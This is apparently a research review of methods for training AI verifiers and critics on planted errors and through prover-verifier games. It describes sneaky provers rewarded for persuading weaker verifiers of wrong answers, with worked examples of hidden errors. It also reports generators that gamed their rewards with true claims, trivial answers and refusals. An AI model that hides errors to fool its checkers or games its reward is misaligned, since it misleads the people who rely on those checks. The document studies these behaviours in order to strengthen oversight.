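(chance it is right × cost saved) − cost of checking it − (chance it is wrong × cost of a false alarm)

Suppose that catching a bug saves 120 minutes, checking a comment takes 10, and a false alarm wastes another 5. A comment is worth making if it has more than a 12% chance of being right. In practice, programmers at OpenAI changed their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. Trębacz and colleagues set a different balance for verifiers that only help to train other models. These verifiers can flag errors more freely because no programmer has to deal with their false alarms.

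Other researchers reward critics for judging solutions correctly. *Critique-Coder* (2025) combined this training with practice at writing code, and its model scored 2.4 points higher on a programming benchmark than a model trained only on writing code. Training only on critiques worked less well than training only on writing code. Like the tests in most of the classroom experiments, this benchmark measured problem solving rather than error detection.

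### Checking that a planted error is really an error

A rule can insert errors much faster than a contractor, but a change to a program doesn't always break it. If a function returns the larger of two numbers, swapping its inputs makes no difference. Pradel and Sen did not check for this, and they describe their altered code only as likely to be incorrect.

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, used tests to solve this problem. They changed each correct Python program in one place and kept the changed version only if it failed a hidden test. For example, one program finds the nth term of an arithmetic sequence, and the changed version multiplies the step by n − 2 instead of n − 1. For the fifth term of a sequence that starts at 1 and rises by 2, it returns 7 instead of 9.

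They then trained two small models to label each program "correct" or "buggy" and, if they answered "buggy", to give an input that exposes the bug. A valid input earned a reward of r. Answering "correct" always earned b, even for a buggy program, to imitate the common situation in which tests fail to reveal a bug. If the model finds a valid input with probability p, answering "buggy" for a buggy program earns pr on average.

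When pr was too far below b, the models learned to call at least four in five buggy programs correct. When pr was three times b, they called about half of the correct programs buggy. Training on planted bugs can therefore produce a poor checker if the reward is poorly chosen, even though the labels are certain.

### Planting an error in a chain of reasoning

A process reward model needs to learn which step of a written argument is wrong, but no hidden test can show this. Chi and Wang (2026), in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, therefore begin with arguments in symbolic logic. They verify every step with a prover, a program that determines whether a conclusion follows from given facts and rules. They then corrupt one step and have the prover recompute all later steps as if the false conclusion were true. After checking that the corrupted step is the first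 invalid one, they translate both the original and corrupted arguments into ordinary language.

In an invented example about a shop's staff, Ana is working today, and each rule says that exactly one of two people works. The error planted in step 2 is reading "exactly one of them works" as "both work or neither does".

| Step | Rule | Correct chain | Corrupted chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Exactly one of Ana and Ben works | Ben is off | Ben is off |
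| 2 | Exactly one of Ben and Carla works | Carla works | Carla is off (planted error) |
| 3 | Exactly one of Carla and Dev works | Dev is off | Dev works |
| 4 | Exactly one of Dev and Eva works | Eva works | Eva is off |

In the corrupted chain, steps 3 and 4 apply their rules correctly to a false fact. If these steps were not recomputed, step 3 would still list Dev as off, which breaks that step's rule because Carla is off too. A verifier could then learn to look for contradictions in later steps without learning to check whether step 2 follows from step 1. *CECOR* (2026), which plants errors in factual claims, limits such inconsistencies by corrupting only one step at a time.

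To confirm the label, the prover checks whether "Carla is off" follows from the rules, the opening fact and step 1. It does not, so step 2 is invalid. Step 1 comes unchanged from the verified chain, so step 2 is also the first invalid step. If the altered conclusion could be derived another way, Chi and Wang would discard the example.

Some errors leave the conclusion true, so they need a different check. Suppose the argument skips step 2 and uses step 3's rule to conclude that Dev is off, without establishing that Carla works. The conclusion is right, but the argument lacks a premise. To catch such errors, Chi and Wang check whether the argument uses a fact before establishing it, applies a rule backwards, goes in a circle or repeats itself.

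### The training set and its results

The training set contains 20,000 items and 11 types of error. The table combines similar types.

| Error | Items | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confusing "and", "or" and "exactly one" | 10,817 | 54.1% |
| Ignoring part of a compound condition | 2,847 | 14.2% |
| Drawing a wrong conclusion from an if-then rule | 2,037 | 10.2% |
| Using an if-then rule backwards | 1,299 | 6.5% |
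| Repeating a step already established | 1,185 | 5.9% |
| Arguing in a circle | 946 | 4.7% |
| Leaving out a needed earlier step | 869 | 4.3% |

The proportions of error types partly reflect the rule templates, in which "exactly one" is common, rather than the mistakes that people or models usually make. Fewer than one item in 20 contains an omission. Counting repetition as an error is questionable, because repeating a valid step doesn't make an argument invalid. In training, Chi and Wang mark the first error and every later step as wrong, so a verifier might learn to reject sound reasoning that follows a harmless repetition.

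Chi and Wang trained verifiers from two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and tested them on seven sets of reasoning questions in ordinary language. For each question, the original model wrote eight solutions. The verifier scored every step and picked the solution whose weakest step scored highest.

| How the solution was chosen | Llama: correct answers | Qwen: correct answers |
|---|---|---|
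| Original model as verifier | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Best existing verifier tested | 57.5% | 61.0% |
| Verifier trained on planted errors | 59.1% | 61.5% |
| Most common answer, as published | 57.4% | 54.0% |
| Most common answer, recalculated | 60.9% | 54.0% |

The trained verifiers clearly beat the original models, but for Qwen the lead over the best existing verifier was only half a percentage point. It is also unclear whether the Llama verifier did better than taking the most common answer. The published average for that method doesn't match the seven scores behind it, which average 60.9%. At least one score must be wrong, because on one test the method's reported number of correct answers is higher than the number of questions with any correct solution among the eight solutions.

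Chi and Wang also tested the Llama verifier on ProcessBench, a set of mathematical solutions in which people have marked the first error. The score combines how well a model locates errors with how well it recognizes sound solutions. The original model scored 4.1 out of 100, rising to 10.0 after training on 5,000 planted errors and 19.2 after training on 20,000. Training on more planted logic errors therefore improved the model's checking of mathematics, but the final score is low. Part of the gain may come from learning how to do the task at all, since the original model scored so close to zero.

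Adding planted errors does not always help. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VersaPRM*, had a language model insert 73,829 errors into correct solutions to questions from many subjects, including law and biology. Adding them to the training data did not significantly improve the process reward model overall. The data already contained 47,163 solutions that another model had marked as flawed, so the planted errors may have added little. No prover checked the inserted steps, so some may also have been harmless.

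### Comparing people and rules

| | Errors planted by people | Errors planted by rule |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Skilled work for every error | Work to write the rules, then little for each error |
| Realism | Real programs, but unusually severe and well-hidden bugs | Artificial arguments built from templates |
| Error types | Anything a contractor can think of and point to | Only types covered by the rules, but in chosen proportions |
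| Certainty of labels | The planted bug is certain, but there may be others | A prover or test can confirm the error |

Chi and Wang's data is less realistic than OpenAI's. One of their arguments concludes that a baker called Monkey Buns never dresses up as a monkey, because he often brings pastries to children's parties and a rule says that exactly one of these things is true. Few raters will meet an argument like this. OpenAI's contractors planted bugs in programs that ChatGPT had written for ordinary requests, although the researchers concede that these bugs differed considerably from natural ones.

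Inserting errors by rule gives more certainty about where the errors are, at least in symbolic arguments. A contractor who plants a bug in ChatGPT's code knows what that bug is, but not whether the code already contained another. Chi and Wang's prover checks the whole chain, so they know that every step before the planted error is valid. However, translating the symbolic argument into ordinary language could still introduce a mistake or make the argument ambiguous.

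In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025), simply asking a language model for bugs produced superficial one-line changes, although a model could in principle plant errors as easily as a rule and as realistically as a person. *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair* (Choi, Kaya and colleagues, 2026) found that training a model to write harder bugs can make them less realistic. *BugPilot* (2025) instead collected bugs that AI agents introduced by accident while working on software. Training models to repair code was more efficient with these bugs than with deliberately planted ones.

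Formal tools can also label natural errors, so no one has to insert them. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification*, had models write formal proofs and used automatic checkers to label 40,000 steps. Training on these labels raised how often a verifier scored a correct step in ProcessBench above an incorrect one, from 67% to 77% for a Llama model and from 76% to 86% for a Qwen model. *LeanPRM* (2026) used the proof checker Lean to label the steps of 10,634 proofs in ordinary language. Verifiers trained on these labels beat those trained on human labels on four of five benchmarks.

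This approach provides reliable labels without artificial mistakes, but only for reasoning that a formal tool can check and only for errors that models make. For example, the flawed proofs behind *LeanPRM* all came from Claude models and may cover a narrower range of errors than a verifier needs to detect. A developer who wants to train a verifier on thousands of examples with missing premises may still have to create those errors deliberately.

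## Training AI checkers against models that write convincing wrong solutions

Planted errors become less useful for training once a checker has learned to spot them. OpenAI's contractors therefore wrote bugs that a current critic missed at least some of the time, but they had to invent each one by hand. Several research groups have instead trained a second model to write the errors, rewarding it whenever the checker misses them.

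### How the prover-verifier game works

Anil and colleagues proposed the basic game in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (2021). A powerful but untrusted model, the prover, tries to convince a weaker but trusted model, the verifier, of a particular answer, whether or not that answer is right. The prover's messages help the verifier only as far as the verifier can check them itself.

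Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, adapted the game to mathematical solutions. Their prover is a single model that is instructed to play either a helpful or a sneaky role. It is rewarded for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in the helpful role and wrong ones in the sneaky role. The verifier sees only the problem and the solution, and is trained to score correct solutions above wrong ones. A solution counts as correct if its final answer matches the known answer.

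The researchers calculate the prover's reward by comparing each solution's score with the average for a batch of solutions to the same problem. A solution at or below the average earns −1 in either role. A solution above the average earns the difference between its score and the average if its answer suits the role, and loses that amount if it doesn't.

| Solution | Verifier's score | Reward in helpful role | Reward in sneaky role |
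|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2 above average | +2 | −2 |
| Wrong | 2 above average | −2 | +2 |
| Correct or wrong | below average | −1 | −1 |

The flat penalty makes being convincing more important than playing the assigned role. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that put the role first, but the helpful and sneaky solutions then developed distinct styles. They suspect a verifier can do well on such data by recognizing the style, without learning to find errors. Under the rule in the table, a very small model could tell helpful from sneaky solutions almost perfectly at the end of the first round, but did little better than chance in the last round.

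Training proceeds as follows:

1. The original prover writes solutions, some of which contain natural errors. The researchers train the verifier on equal numbers of correct and wrong ones.
2. They train the prover in both roles against this verifier, which stays fixed.
3. They add the prover's new solutions to the data and train a fresh verifier on the mixture.
4. They train a fresh prover against the new verifier, and the cycle repeats.

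The prover's errors should grow subtler because each verifier trains on the tricks that fooled its predecessor, so those tricks stop earning a reward. As long as a blatant arithmetic mistake still works, training doesn't push the prover to find subtler ones. But the prover is rewarded for whatever this particular verifier misses rather than for subtlety itself, and that could be a subtle error or just an odd phrase that raises the verifier's scores.

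Kirchner and colleagues prove that in an idealized game, play is stable only when the helpful prover is always right and convincing and the verifier rejects every wrong solution. The proof assumes that provers can write anything and does not guarantee that real training reaches this stable state.

### The 2024 experiment

The prover and verifier both came from the GPT-4 family. In the main experiment, the prover's initial training used about 1,000 times as much computing power as the verifier's. The problems were grade-school word problems. In one, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45.

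OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) shows two sneaky answers to this problem. In round 1, the prover correctly found that Shawna is 9 but calculated 5 times 9 as 36. In round 3, it multiplied Aliya's age by 5 instead of 3, which made Shawna 15 and her father 75. All the arithmetic in the round 3 answer is right, so a reader has to check it against the problem to find the mistake.

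Another sneaky solution from round 3 calculates how many gallons of paint are needed to cover 1,150 square feet of wall, at 400 square feet per gallon. The prover gave 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25 and rounded up to four gallons. The correct answer is 2.875, so three gallons are enough. The rounding helps hide the error because the reader expects the number to change at that point.

To measure this trend, the researchers had GPT-4 rate small portions of the sneaky solutions. The average rating rose over the rounds, but the worst portion of each solution still scored very low. The errors were confined to a smaller part of the text, but GPT-4 could still detect them.

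The verifier also became harder to fool. New provers trained solely to deceive it generally needed more training to succeed against versions from later rounds. When the verifier had a hundredth of the prover's computing power, no attack succeeded after the first round within the 8,000 training steps allowed. Verifiers with a thousandth of the prover's power remained vulnerable to some attacks until round 4.

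The game worked badly when the verifier was much smaller or much larger than this. When the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power, training became unstable and the prover wrote gibberish. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust from round to round. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a prover of the same size can predict the verifier's mistakes too easily, although they could not rule out poorly chosen training settings as the cause.

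### How well people judged the solutions

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that machine-learning researchers have mainly used these games to make a model's outputs easier for a weaker verifier to check. Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI had the same aim. When they trained a prover only to get answers right, its solutions became long and confusing, and people with limited time made nearly twice as many errors in judging them. The researchers wanted to know whether solutions written for a small verifier would also be easier for people to check.

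In the main study, 75 contractors judged whether solutions were correct. They had 45 seconds for each solution, with no calculator or scratch paper, and saw equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions. The researchers tested sneaky solutions only in an earlier pilot.

| | Helpful prover's solutions | Sneaky prover's solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Contractors | 75, of whom the analysis excluded 4 | 10 |
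| Time per solution | 45 seconds | 1 minute |
| Order of rounds | mixed | earliest first, over a month |
| Accuracy in later rounds | higher | lower, from a fairly high start |

Kirchner and colleagues plot these results without stating the percentages. By the end of training, people judged the helpful prover's solutions about as accurately as those of the original model, which had learned from human-written mathematics. The helpful prover also solved considerably more problems.

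The contractors' improvement on helpful solutions is good evidence that these solutions became easier to check. Half the solutions were wrong, so contractors could not have raised their accuracy just by accepting more of them. The four contractors the researchers excluded had done no better than chance.

The evidence on sneaky solutions is much weaker. The contractors in the pilot saw the later rounds last, so they may have missed more errors because they were tired. Practice could just as well have helped them catch errors, hiding part of a real decline. The researchers describe the pilot as potentially flawed.

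Neither study trained people to find errors. Contractors in the main study never learned whether their judgments were right, and the researchers limited each person to four hours partly to prevent learning. The results therefore can't show whether practice on sneaky solutions makes people better checkers. Trainers could still use solutions from the game for such practice, starting with errors from the early rounds and then moving to later ones. To test this, researchers would need to give some trainees feedback on these errors, then measure everyone's hits and false alarms on solutions that didn't come from a sneaky prover.

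### Separating the solution from the explanation

The helpful prover kept only about half of the accuracy gained by training for correctness alone. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports 60% accuracy for the helpful prover and 80% for the prover trained only for correctness. Kim and Lee tried to avoid this loss, called the "legibility tax", by dividing the work between two models. They first trained a solver only to get answers right, then froze it and trained a translator to rewrite its solutions in a form that the verifier could check.

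The translator has two roles. In the faithful role, it must keep the solver's answer, even when it's wrong. Being convincing raises the translator's reward when the solver is right and lowers it when the solver is wrong, so training doesn't encourage the translator to make the solver's mistakes look good. In the sneaky role, the translator receives the true answer and has to argue convincingly for a different one.

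Kim and Lee used Llama 2 7B for the solver and translator and a smaller Qwen model as the verifier. They tested accuracy on 1,024 grade-school problems:

| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Original model | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver with faithful translator | 56.9% |
| Prover from the ordinary game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so it could not have lost much accuracy. The gap between Kim and Lee's game and the ordinary one is harder to interpret. They stopped the ordinary game at round 4, when the sneaky prover could no longer catch up, but ran their own for eight rounds. They also acknowledge that the ordinary prover could not reason before writing its explanation, which may account for much of its poor result.

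They did not test whether people found the translations easier to check, and one of their examples gives some reason for doubt. A library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, so the total is 42 + 126 = 168. Before training, the sneaky translator reached 168 but then added yesterday's 42 books again, giving 210. After eight rounds, it correctly listed 42 books for yesterday and 126 for today, but gave 126 as the answer without adding the two figures.

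The faithful translation from round 8 also lists 42 and 126, then gives the correct answer, 168, without showing the addition. A reader has to do the sum to tell it from the deceptive one. Kim and Lee praise the faithful version for getting straight to the point, and the sum is easy here. But in a harder problem, a translator that learns to leave out steps its verifier doesn't need could make it harder for a person to check the solution.

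### The Self-Play Critic

*SPC* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies adversarial training to single steps. Its Self-Play Critic reads a partial solution, comments on the last step and judges whether that step is correct. The critic's opponent, a "sneaky generator", turns correct steps into wrong ones. Both began as copies of Qwen 2.5 7B and first learned their tasks from PRM800K, a collection of model-written solutions whose steps people have labelled as right or wrong.

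Suppose a coat costs £80 after a 20% discount, and the question is what it would cost with 10% off the original price instead. The game might go like this:

1. A solver model writes a correct step: £80 is 80% of the original price, so the original price was 80 ÷ 0.8 = £100.
2. The generator picks one of five types of error, such as using a wrong rule, and rewrites the step: the discount was 20%, so the original price was 80 × 1.2 = £96.
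3. The solver completes the solution eight times from each version. From the original step, it reaches the right answer, £90, seven times. From the rewritten step, it never does, and usually gets £86.40.
4. The rewritten step counts as an error because completions succeeded at least 75% of the time from the original step and never from the new one.
5. The critic judges the new step. If it accepts the step, the generator earns +1 and the critic −1. If it flags the step, the rewards are reversed.

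If just one completion from the new step had reached £90, the rewrite would not have counted and the generator would have lost a point, even though the step is wrong. The critic also judges correct steps, so it can't win by flagging everything.

Chen and colleagues tested the critic on three sets of human-labelled steps. Half of the steps were flawed. Their averages give equal weight to the share of sound steps accepted and the share of flawed steps flagged. For PRM800K and DeltaBench, d′ can also be calculated from the published rates.

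| | Before the game | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProcessBench: average | 70.8% | 76.8% | 77.7% |
| PRM800K: average | 71.0% | 72.8% | 75.8% |
| PRM800K: hit rate | 74.2% | 86.1% | 76.9% |
| PRM800K: false-alarm rate | 32.2% | 40.6% | 25.2% |
| PRM800K: d′ | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.40 |
| DeltaBench: average | 54.9% | 58.8% | 60.5% |
| DeltaBench: hit rate | 64.0% | 49.3% | 52.8% |
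| DeltaBench: false-alarm rate | 54.1% | 31.6% | 31.8% |
| DeltaBench: d′ | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.54 |

The critic became better at telling flawed steps from sound ones on both benchmarks for which d′ is available. On DeltaBench, which contains long chains of thought unlike those in its training, its criterion for flagging a step also rose sharply, and it missed 47% of the flawed steps, up from 36% before the game. Someone who mainly wants to avoid missed errors would have to lower that criterion before using the critic on such material.

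The critic can also guide a solver by making it rewrite any step the critic rejects. This raised a larger Qwen model's accuracy on 500 competition problems from 78% to 83%.

### Which errors the filter excludes

Some filter is necessary because a generator can fool a checker without making an error. In *Hallucination Self-Play*, Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a generator to write claims that a given document did not support, and a detector to catch them. The generator learned to earn rewards by writing true claims, which the detector correctly did not flag. The researchers added checks for a missing correct answer or for names that appeared nowhere in the document. The generator then began producing trivial answers and refusals, which the researchers had to penalize separately.

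The Self-Play Critic's filter avoids most of these tricks because a true or trivial step would rarely stop the solver from succeeding. But it defines an error by its effect on the final answer, which many real errors don't change. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), models given reasoning with inserted arithmetic errors often still reached the right final answer without mentioning the error. The filter would exclude such errors, as well as omitted steps that the solver silently fills in. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) trains solvers to recover from corrupted reasoning. As solvers get better at this, the filter will exclude more errors.

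The filter is also likely to exclude invalid arguments for true conclusions, such as the flawed proof that n is even if n² is even. The method can't be used in fields where questions have no single checkable answer, such as legal argument.

The 75% rule also excludes errors made where the solver is struggling. About 90% of the training data came from problems that the solver got right in only one or two of four attempts, but a step passes only if the solver succeeds from that point at least three times in four. This probably favours steps after the hardest part of a problem, although a model is more likely to go wrong naturally in the hardest part.

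The filter can also label a sound step as wrong. If the solver succeeds 40% of the time from a valid but awkward rewritten step, four completions will all fail in about 13% of cases (0.6⁴). More completions would reduce this risk, but Chen and colleagues do not state how many they used.

### Keeping the errors difficult

The main argument for adversarial training is that the generator's errors get harder to catch as the checker improves. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) gives an example from a problem about rolling a die. The generator first miscounted the odd faces. Midway through training it misread the problem's conditions, and later it took a plain average of probabilities where the problem needed a weighted one.

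The generator earns +1 for a wrong step that the verifier accepts, 0 for a wrong step that the verifier catches, and −1 for a step that is still correct. An automatic comparison with a reference solution determines whether a step is wrong, so a step can count as wrong even if it leads to the right answer. In one test, a solver cancelled a common factor at a point where that factor was zero and still got the expected result. The adversarially trained verifier flagged the step, but a verifier trained on data that relied on final answers did not.

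Juneja and colleagues report that solvers guided by their verifier scored 3.4 percentage points higher on average than solvers guided by the best existing verifier. A simple average of their individual scores gives a lead of 2.3 points. The two verifiers also learned from different kinds of data, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the lead came from training against an adaptive opponent.

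The Self-Play Critic's training rounds roughly separate these effects. In round 1, the critic trained on errors from a generator that had learned to imitate labelled mistakes but had not yet trained against the critic. This round produced 6.0 of the 6.9 points gained on ProcessBench. Round 2 introduced errors from the adapted generator and added the other 0.9 points on ProcessBench, along with 3.0 of the 4.8 points gained on PRM800K. It also roughly doubled the training data, which may explain part of its contribution. Planted errors clearly helped this critic, but the evidence that they had to come from a generator that adapted to it is weak.

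The difficulty also did not keep pace with the critic by itself. After round 1, the generator fooled the updated critic only 13.2% of the time. When Chen and colleagues trained on data from this pairing, the critic's ProcessBench score fell from 76.8% to 72.0%. They got the final 77.7% by pairing the updated generator with the original critic, which it fooled 32.5% of the time. A generator that is too strong can also be a problem. Yang and colleagues allow for this by having the detector judge each false claim ten times. The generator gets a reward of 0.7 for a claim that the detector catches three times, but nothing for one that it never catches.

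### Errors that fool only one checker

Errors that fool one verifier may not resemble those that fool people or other models. GPT-4 could detect the flaws that OpenAI's small verifier missed. A checker trained on such flaws may learn to avoid its own mistakes without getting better at finding errors that a stronger model or a person would miss.

In the pilot with sneaky solutions, people seemed to find the later errors harder too, which suggests some overlap between people and models. But when OpenAI's researchers rewarded a prover only for being convincing, with no helpful or sneaky role, the verifier became somewhat harder to fool, while people did not become significantly better at judging the prover's solutions. Both findings come from the same flawed pilot, so neither is conclusive.

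Research on persuasion gives indirect reason to expect that different errors will fool models and people. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) compared models' judgments of whether an argument would change someone's mind with what had persuaded people. Every model agreed only slightly with the human results. The models gave more weight than people did to signs of credibility and to whether the argument stayed on topic, and less to novelty and emotional engagement. A generator that learns to exploit these preferences might write errors that look authoritative to a model but not to a person. However, persuading someone of an opinion is different from getting them to accept a wrong calculation.

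A checker also learns only from errors that the generator it trains against can produce. The checker trained by Juneja and colleagues repeatedly accepted solutions that used theorems whose conditions didn't hold. In one case, a solution applied a test for alternating series to a series whose signs did not alternate term by term. The researchers suspect that their generator was too weak to write errors of this kind. Consistent with this, a larger generator improved results more than a larger checker did.

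One remedy is to keep the generator's output similar to real examples. Choi and colleagues found that bug-writing models drift towards unrealistic bugs, so they rewarded their generator for bugs resembling a small reference set and mixed reference bugs into the repair model's training. Compared with ordinary self-play, this raised the repair rate by 11 percentage points for bugs written by language models and by 3.4 points for bugs that originated with people. They trained the repair model on programs known to be broken, so the result does not show that the method would help a checker decide whether a program is broken.

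## Whether AI checkers trained on planted errors catch natural ones

In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (December 2025), Wu, Kapur, Sahai and Russell, of the University of California, Berkeley, compared how well the same checker catches planted and natural errors in the same task. Neither CriticGPT's success outside code nor the weak evidence of transfer in students shows how the two compare.

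Wu and colleagues took the idea from self-driving cars. Engineers had trained a driving system only on perfect examples, and on the road it drifted until it straddled the edge of its lane, because none of the examples showed how to recover. The engineers fixed this by shifting the camera off course during training and teaching the system to steer back. Wu and colleagues wanted to know whether planted mistakes would similarly teach a language model to notice and repair its own errors.

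### Planting errors in multiplication and Sudoku

The researchers used three small models, from the Qwen2.5, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 families, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters each. The models multiplied four-digit numbers or solved four-by-four Sudoku puzzles, writing out every step. For each task, the researchers trained one version of each model on only correct chains of thought and another on a mix of 80% correct chains and 20% chains with one to four planted errors.

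They planted each error as follows:

1. They replaced a correct step with a wrong one. In one chain, 9,872 + 86,380 became 106,252 instead of 96,252, because the planted error treats a column that adds up to 9 as if it added up to 10.
2. They added a recognition step, "Ah! I made a mistake."
3. They added the original, correct step.

In training, the wrong step was masked from the loss, so the model read it but did not learn to write it, though it did learn to write the recognition of the error and the correction.

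To make the planted errors realistic, the researchers looked at the mistakes models made after training on clean chains, then wrote rules to imitate them. In Sudoku, half the planted errors were invalid moves, and the other half filled a cell that could still have held more than one number.

The test cut off a chain of reasoning just after its first error and let the model continue. The error counted as recognized if the model pointed out a mistake in its next step, and as corrected if the step after that was right. The natural errors came from the version trained on clean chains rather than the version being tested, although both started as the same model.

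| | Planted errors recognized | Natural errors recognized |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |
| Gemma, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen, multiplication | 100% | 78% |

Recognition also fell sharply in all three combinations of model and task other than Qwen on multiplication. Even there, the share of errors Qwen corrected fell from 99% to 40%. It often flagged a mistake and then repeated the same wrong step.

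A stricter threshold for flagging errors can't explain the drop, because the same model was tested on both sets with the same threshold. It must have treated the natural errors as less suspicious. However, the researchers did not count how often the model needlessly corrected sound steps, so they have hit rates but no false-alarm rates.

Training on planted errors also did little to improve the final answers. Accuracy in multiplication rose by less than 5 percentage points. In Sudoku it rose by about 10 points for Qwen and Llama, and not at all for Gemma.

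### Why a complete list of errors was not enough

Wu and colleagues tested one obvious explanation for multiplication, that the planted errors differed from the natural ones. They took 100 chains in which a clean-trained model had made a calculation error, cut each one off just before the error, and used their rules to generate 10,000 wrong steps at that point. The exact natural error appeared at least once for 95.3% of Qwen's errors, 96.0% of Llama's and 99.0% of Gemma's.

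That standard is lenient, because an error that the rules produce only once in 3,300 attempts has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 10,000. But for about 70% of Qwen's errors and 30% of Gemma's, the rules produced the exact wrong number more than 15% of the time. Among the planted types, only carrying mistakes produce the same wrong number that often, so most of Qwen's natural errors were probably of a kind that appeared often in its training.

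The researchers did not report this check for Sudoku, where the fall from 94% to 8% occurred. The natural Sudoku errors may have included a different mix of invalid and premature moves. So only the multiplication results provide evidence that recognition fell even though the list of errors was nearly complete.

Wu and colleagues conclude that the context of an error matters as well as its content. Their rules planted errors at random steps, but a model's natural errors occur at the steps that are hard for it. The clean-trained Qwen model got 92% of the seven-step multiplication problems right, so it went wrong at roughly one step in 90. Only about one planted error in 90 would therefore have landed on a step the model was about to get wrong. A model could miss many of those and still recognize nearly 100% of planted errors.

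The researchers leave the mechanism open, but one simple possibility is that a model checks an addition by redoing it in some form. It gets most steps right, so its answer usually differs from a planted error. At a step where it tends to go wrong, it gets the same wrong answer and doesn't detect the error. This would also explain why Qwen repeated errors it had just announced.

Qwen's multiplication results, although they are the exception, are the clearest evidence that context matters. Qwen recognized almost every planted error, so it missed no common type. Yet it missed 22% of the natural errors, and only about 5% of its natural errors were ones the rules had failed to produce. Gemma's larger drop is harder to interpret because Gemma also missed 17% of the planted errors, and its natural errors may mostly have been of types that it missed wherever they occurred.

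Qwen may have kept more of its ability to recognize errors because the planted errors were closer in frequency to its natural errors than to Gemma's. But this Qwen model also specializes in mathematics, and two models are too few to separate these explanations.

The researchers considered whether checking a multiplication step might be as hard as doing it. To test this, they chose Sudoku, where checking a move only requires looking at the puzzle's constraints, but finding one requires a search. Recognition of natural errors also collapsed in Sudoku. Giving more weight to the recognition and correction steps in training made no significant difference.

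These results don't show that planted errors are generally useless for training checkers. The models were tiny by current standards, and the tasks were toy problems. The models also had to interrupt a solution in progress, while a reviewer of a finished solution can see the conclusion and compare distant steps. A reviewer may also be a different model from the solver, with different weaknesses.

### A verifier that did learn from planted errors

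Training on planted errors worked better for a verifier that could compare each step with a text. In *SAFE*, Kwon, Yoon and Hwang (2026) built one for questions that require facts from several passages. One question was whether Missisa Lake and Lake Eden are in the same country. A solver placed Lake Eden in New York because one passage describes a community there called Eden, although another passage puts the lake in Alberta, Canada. The verifier checks each step as the solver writes it. If the passages don't support the step, the verifier gives the solver the type of error, an explanation and advice on how to continue.

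Kwon and colleagues trained their first verifier on errors that a larger model had planted in correct solutions. They then looked for situations it repeatedly mishandled, such as similar names and comparisons of numbers. They added 848 hard cases that followed these patterns, with feedback written by the larger model. These cases made up about 7% of the final training set.

The table shows how often five solvers answered correctly, averaged over three sets of questions.

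| Solver | No verifier | Verifier trained on planted errors | Verifier with hard cases added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 77.8% | 83.2% | 86.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 80.7% | 85.2% | 85.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.6% | 79.3% | 85.4% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 80.6% | 82.7% | 86.3% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 78.0% | 83.3% | 84.3% |
| Average | 76.7% | 82.7% | 85.6% |

The verifier in this test faced natural errors, made by the solvers themselves. Training on planted errors alone still raised accuracy by 6.0 points, and adding the hard cases raised it by another 2.9. Most of the benefit therefore came without examples chosen to resemble the solvers' real mistakes.

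The verifier was a trained copy of Qwen 3 8B. When it checked that same model, planted errors helped least (2.1 points), and the hard cases helped more (3.6 points). We would expect this if planted errors teach a model least about its own weaknesses, as the multiplication results suggest. But with only five solvers, the pattern could be chance.

Answer accuracy also doesn't measure the share of errors the verifier caught. The verifier's advice came originally from a much stronger model, so it may have helped the solvers find answers as well as notice errors. With only the diagnosis and no advice, Llama's accuracy was 77.9%, compared with 85.4% with both and 66.6% on its own. The researchers did not test the effect of adding 848 ordinary planted errors instead. The added cases were so few that quantity alone probably doesn't explain their effect, but the experiment can't show whether they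 helped because they were natural or because they were hard.

### Training on models' own mistakes

Developers can avoid the mismatch by training a checker on errors that models make naturally. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Critique to Verify*, saved the solutions that mathematics models wrote during their own training. They gave a small model each solution and a correct one, and had it write a critique ending in a verdict. They kept a critique only if its verdict matched whether the solution's final answer was right. They then trained a verifier, first to imitate these critiques and then, by reinforcement learning, to reach correct verdicts.

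They tested the verifier by having a solver write 16 solutions to each problem and weighting the vote among them by the verifier's judgements.

| Method of choosing the answer | 1.5B solver | 7B solver |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 55.7% | 61.8% |
| Verifier after imitation only | 55.5% | 62.2% |
| Verifier after reinforcement learning | 58.2% | 63.0% |

The gains over simple voting were modest, and there were almost none after training by imitation alone, so natural errors alone were not enough to produce a useful verifier. Wu and colleagues trained their models only by imitation, which may partly explain their result. Yang and colleagues did not train a matching verifier on planted errors, so it is unclear how much using natural errors helped.

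Their data also had problems that planted errors avoid. In two manual checks of 30 critiques, about a fifth of the explanations were wrong even though the verdicts were right. Reinforcement learning also taught the verifier to call nearly everything wrong when about three quarters of the training solutions were wrong. Using equal numbers of right and wrong solutions fixed this.

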